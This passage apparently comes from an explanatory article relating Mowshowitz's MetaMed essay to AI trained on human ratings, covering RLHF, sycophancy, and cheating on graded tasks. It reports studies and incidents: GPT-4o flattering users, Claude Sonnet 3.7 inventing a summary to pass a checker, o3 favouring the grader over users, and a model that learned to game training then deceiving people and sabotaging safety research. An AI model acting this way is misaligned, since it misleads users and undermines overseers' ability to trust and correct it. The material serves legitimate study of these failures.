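Other people have used the essay's phrase to describe how a person can learn the wrong lesson from success. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that people recommend starting a company as an especially "real" thing to do, although it can consist largely of passing tests set by investors who share an idea of what a business looks like. Because the feedback comes through other people's approval, a founder who learns from it may get better at winning approval while believing that they are getting better at building companies. MetaMed's managers faced a similar problem in deciding what to learn from complaints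 about formatting.

Mowshowitz later wrote about "simulacra levels", which he and other rationalists adapted from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. In *Simulacra Levels Summary*, he explains them with the sentence "There is a lion across the river." At the first level, the speaker says this because there is a lion. At the second, the speaker wants others to stay on this side, whether or not there is a lion. At the third, the speaker says it to show that they belong with the people who say such things, and at the fourth, because it feels like the thing to say. He thinks that groups tend to drift up the levels until ignoring reality harms them, much as he expects markets to drift towards appearance in the essay. A reply to the LessWrong question *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?* suggests that the scheme combines two related ideas, one of which is the gradual replacement of an original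 concept by exaggerations and lies. The scheme can also help work out what a speaker is doing with a sentence, which matters for MetaMed's evidence. In the essay, Mowshowitz takes "I believe you" at the first level, as a report of what the patient thought. A patient who said it to be kind to an earnest founder was speaking at the third level and had never been convinced.

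## Whether the argument applies to AI trained on proxies

The essay never mentions AI, but its argument might extend to AI models because companies train them partly on people's ratings. Someone rating an answer has much the same problem as a patient reading a MetaMed report. Both have limited time to judge work they might not be able to do themselves, and they must go by what they can see.

### What Mowshowitz says about AI

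Mowshowitz discussed this problem near the end of the 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking. Some AI safety researchers hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one. If it is, a weaker model can grade a stronger one. GPT-4 could grade GPT-5, GPT-5 could grade GPT-6, and people could keep control of systems far more capable than they are.

Mowshowitz agrees that judging is easier than making for tables and aeroplanes, but he doubts that this is true in general. Telling whether someone else's program will eventually stop can be very hard, even though writing one that does is simple. He also thinks it is easier to write code that mostly works than to find every bug in someone else's code.

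Mowshowitz told Greenberg that a model in training cannot distinguish what people want from what they reward by mistake. If the model invents a surprising fact and the rater believes it, the model gets the same reward as it would for a true one. He expects capable models to exploit any systematic error in the grading, and he expects the errors to compound when each model grades the next. This closely resembles his complaint about MetaMed's customers. He and Greenberg had discussed the company and the essay earlier, but neither man mentioned them in this part of the conversation.

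He returned to the subject in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), a response to OpenAI's explanation of why an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or useful. Mowshowitz argues that using thumbs-up ratings as a reward will produce sycophancy "up to an absurd level". He also expects trouble wherever the best outcome for the typical user differs from the best outcome on average. If a model's encouragement mildly pleases 99 people but persuades the hundredth to quit a job they badly need, the model still gets 99 thumbs-up.

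The same post discusses specification gaming, where an AI system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Mowshowitz says a model rewarded for cheating on some tasks will learn to cheat in general. He thinks that as models improve and developers train them on more and harder tasks, some of those tasks will almost certainly reward cheating.

The post sounds most like the essay when it quotes the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear. Shear warns that a model trained only to imitate good answers can end up "cargo culting", or copying how the answers look without regard for what they were meant to achieve. MetaMed's contractors did something similar. Mowshowitz says he would put Shear's point differently but mostly doesn't disagree, and he doesn't mention the essay.

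### How training on human ratings works

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers. People then compare or score the model's answers. The next stage needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the developer uses their ratings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new answer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the main model to make it more likely to write the kinds of answer that scored well.

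*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer's quality. *R\** is how good the answer really is, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. *R*<sup>human</sup> is how good a person with a few minutes thinks it is, and *R*<sup>train</sup> is the reward model's score. Developers want to raise *R\**, but training directly raises only *R*<sup>train</sup>.

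The parts correspond to those of the essay as follows.

| In the essay | In training on ratings |
|---|---|
| Patient judging a report | Person rating an answer |
| Medical report | Model's answer |
| Expensive, professional look | Whatever makes an answer seem right in a few minutes |
| Firms that survive | Behaviours that score well and become more common |

The last row fits AI better than it fits MetaMed. MetaMed's managers chose to spend more on presentation, whereas AI training works by selecting whatever scores well.

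An invented example shows when this selection goes wrong. A model can either check its work or bluff. Its checked answers are right 80% of the time and written plainly, while its bluffs are right 50% of the time but sound authoritative. Raters approve every correct answer, 20% of the wrong plain ones, and 70% of the wrong authoritative ones. Checking earns approval 84% of the time (80 + 4) and bluffing 85% (50 + 35), so training slightly favors bluffing. If raters approved fewer than 68% of the wrong authoritative answers, training would favor checking. Raters can therefore make some mistakes, as long as they approve checked answers more often than bluffs.

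The reward model adds a source of error that MetaMed did not have, because it can favor things that no rater wants. MetaMed's customers at least liked the polish they were paying for. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts a case in which OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT began bringing them up.

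### Convincing answers and correct ones

Wen and colleagues measured whether training on ratings makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training. They earned more for correct verdicts, so unlike some of MetaMed's customers, they had a clear reason to care about the thing.

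| Task | Rise in share of answers judges approved | Wrong answers judges accepted, before training | Wrong answers judges accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier.

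The experiment behind these figures had serious problems, so they support the essay's argument less strongly than they appear to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code and found that the reward models in the story task never received the story. The model being trained received only a short opening piece, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could rarely do better than guess, so training could do little except make its guesses sound more convincing.

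Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the story task with a newer model that wrote out its reasoning, and showed the story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it did not repeat the original pattern of accuracy falling while reward rose. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. The last test does not fully support this, because the newer model or the written reasoning may also have mattered. They did not repeat the human judging or retrain a model on the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

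Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that cutting texts short is common in training software and that real raters have no time to check long documents. The point about raters is fair, and was also true of MetaMed's patients. But in the experiment, the model that had to answer was also not given the story. This resembles a market in which no research firm can read the medical literature, so firms can compete only on presentation. The rerun suggests that training can favor the thing when the model can produce it and the reward model can detect it. Mowshowitz's prediction that "only the symbolic representation remains" holds only if at least one of those conditions fails.

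### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say it has already happened in products, though with feedback from users rather than hired raters. MetaMed's customers were more like users than hired raters, since nobody paid them to judge a report accurately.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

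Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, whose results generally looked good, and tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

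This is the closest of the three cases to MetaMed. Users rewarded what was pleasant to read, people inside the company noticed that something was wrong, and managers followed the users. But OpenAI changed several things at once and gives only an "early assessment" of the causes, with no figures on how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI could also withdraw the update within days, whereas MetaMed had no way to change what its customers rewarded.

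Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had learned too little. He wanted the expert testers to have a veto over releases, and he noted that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them, which should have asked for a summary of an article, was empty. The model had information showing that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. Mowshowitz says MetaMed's contractors also produced work that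 would pass if nobody looked closely.

All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the task in most of the eight situations, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning, and found gaming 32% to 170% more frequent afterward. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models struggled with the more complicated situations and could not always get far enough to cheat. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting them give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

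The leading models in that study date from 2025. Rogero's survey covers some newer ones and finds no simple trend. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had run on the same test system. But Rogero also cites three comparisons across models with mixed results. In two, more capable models generally gamed tasks more, though each had one company's models as an exception. The third had the opposite result.

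For sycophancy, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has the broadest comparison. Every model it tested gave people more considerations for their view than against it. Sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024, though it should have risen if commercial pressure were steadily driving out honest answers. Developers may be resisting that pressure, or models may already be about as flattering as users will tolerate. Chatbots that the researchers deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarize people's choices, so ordinary flattery may do less harm than its frequency suggests.

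### Who wants the symbol

Mowshowitz thought many of MetaMed's customers wanted the symbolic representation, but AI developers usually want the thing and reward a proxy because they can't measure the thing well enough. For example, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. A developer dealing with a model is like MetaMed dealing with its contractors, since it wants a finished job but rewards signs of one. Goodhart's law explains this part of the comparison without Hanson's theory of signalling.

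The essay applies more directly, however, to a developer's relationship with its customers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. A company that trained its model to disagree more might lose those people to a competitor, much as a research firm with plain reports might lose patients.

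It is unclear whether these users want the symbol. In some of the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. They apparently believed they were getting an honest opinion, so they are more like a patient who mistakes good design for good research than a host who buys a famous wine label. Other users may want support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research which found that AI systems endorse people's actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want to know who was right or may want to feel better, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which.

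### Commitment to the thing

MetaMed's staff could add attractive layouts to their research and still care whether patients recovered. Training an AI on a proxy changes the model that does the work, so the model may end up pursuing the proxy instead of the real goal.

Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers gave o3 beliefs about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as its training went on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that a model that learned to game its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. By Mowshowitz's account, though, learning to impress customers at MetaMed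 did not make anyone a worse researcher.

Any commitment to the thing may therefore have to come from the developer's staff. They can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did, or change how they train it. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning to do from the training data. But staff can only correct problems they notice. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's answers are human judges too, and that a model which has become better at convincing judges may also convince them.

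### Work that can be checked

In some AI work, a model gains little by only appearing to succeed. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before, however the proof looks. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem entered into the checker is the one they meant to prove, but then a model rewarded for passing the check has to produce a valid proof. MetaMed's patients had no comparable way to check the company's work.

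Software tests fall in between, because a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues based their model's reward on only the two easiest tests for each program. In one example, the program the model wrote after training passed every test the human judge had devised but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easier to find. Better tests would help, but Rogero reports that as coding models outgrow the tools that check them, checking code may become a bigger obstacle than writing it. In 2023, Mowshowitz had made a similar point about bugs.

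MetaMed's contractors failed at tasks that the company could not fully specify, and AI developers have a similar problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that specification gaming limits the use of reinforcement learning to teach skills that are hard to verify. But a model may also do badly on an open-ended task without faking anything, because its developer had no reliable way to reward good work in training and the model never learned to do the task well. The developer would then need better training examples more than stricter supervision.

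Sycophancy also seems to be worse where answers are hard to check. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described the two subjects as exceptions. Users can't easily test advice on questions like whether a marriage is worth saving. But people also often seek comfort on these subjects, so the figures don't show whether users misjudged the advice or got the comfort they wanted.
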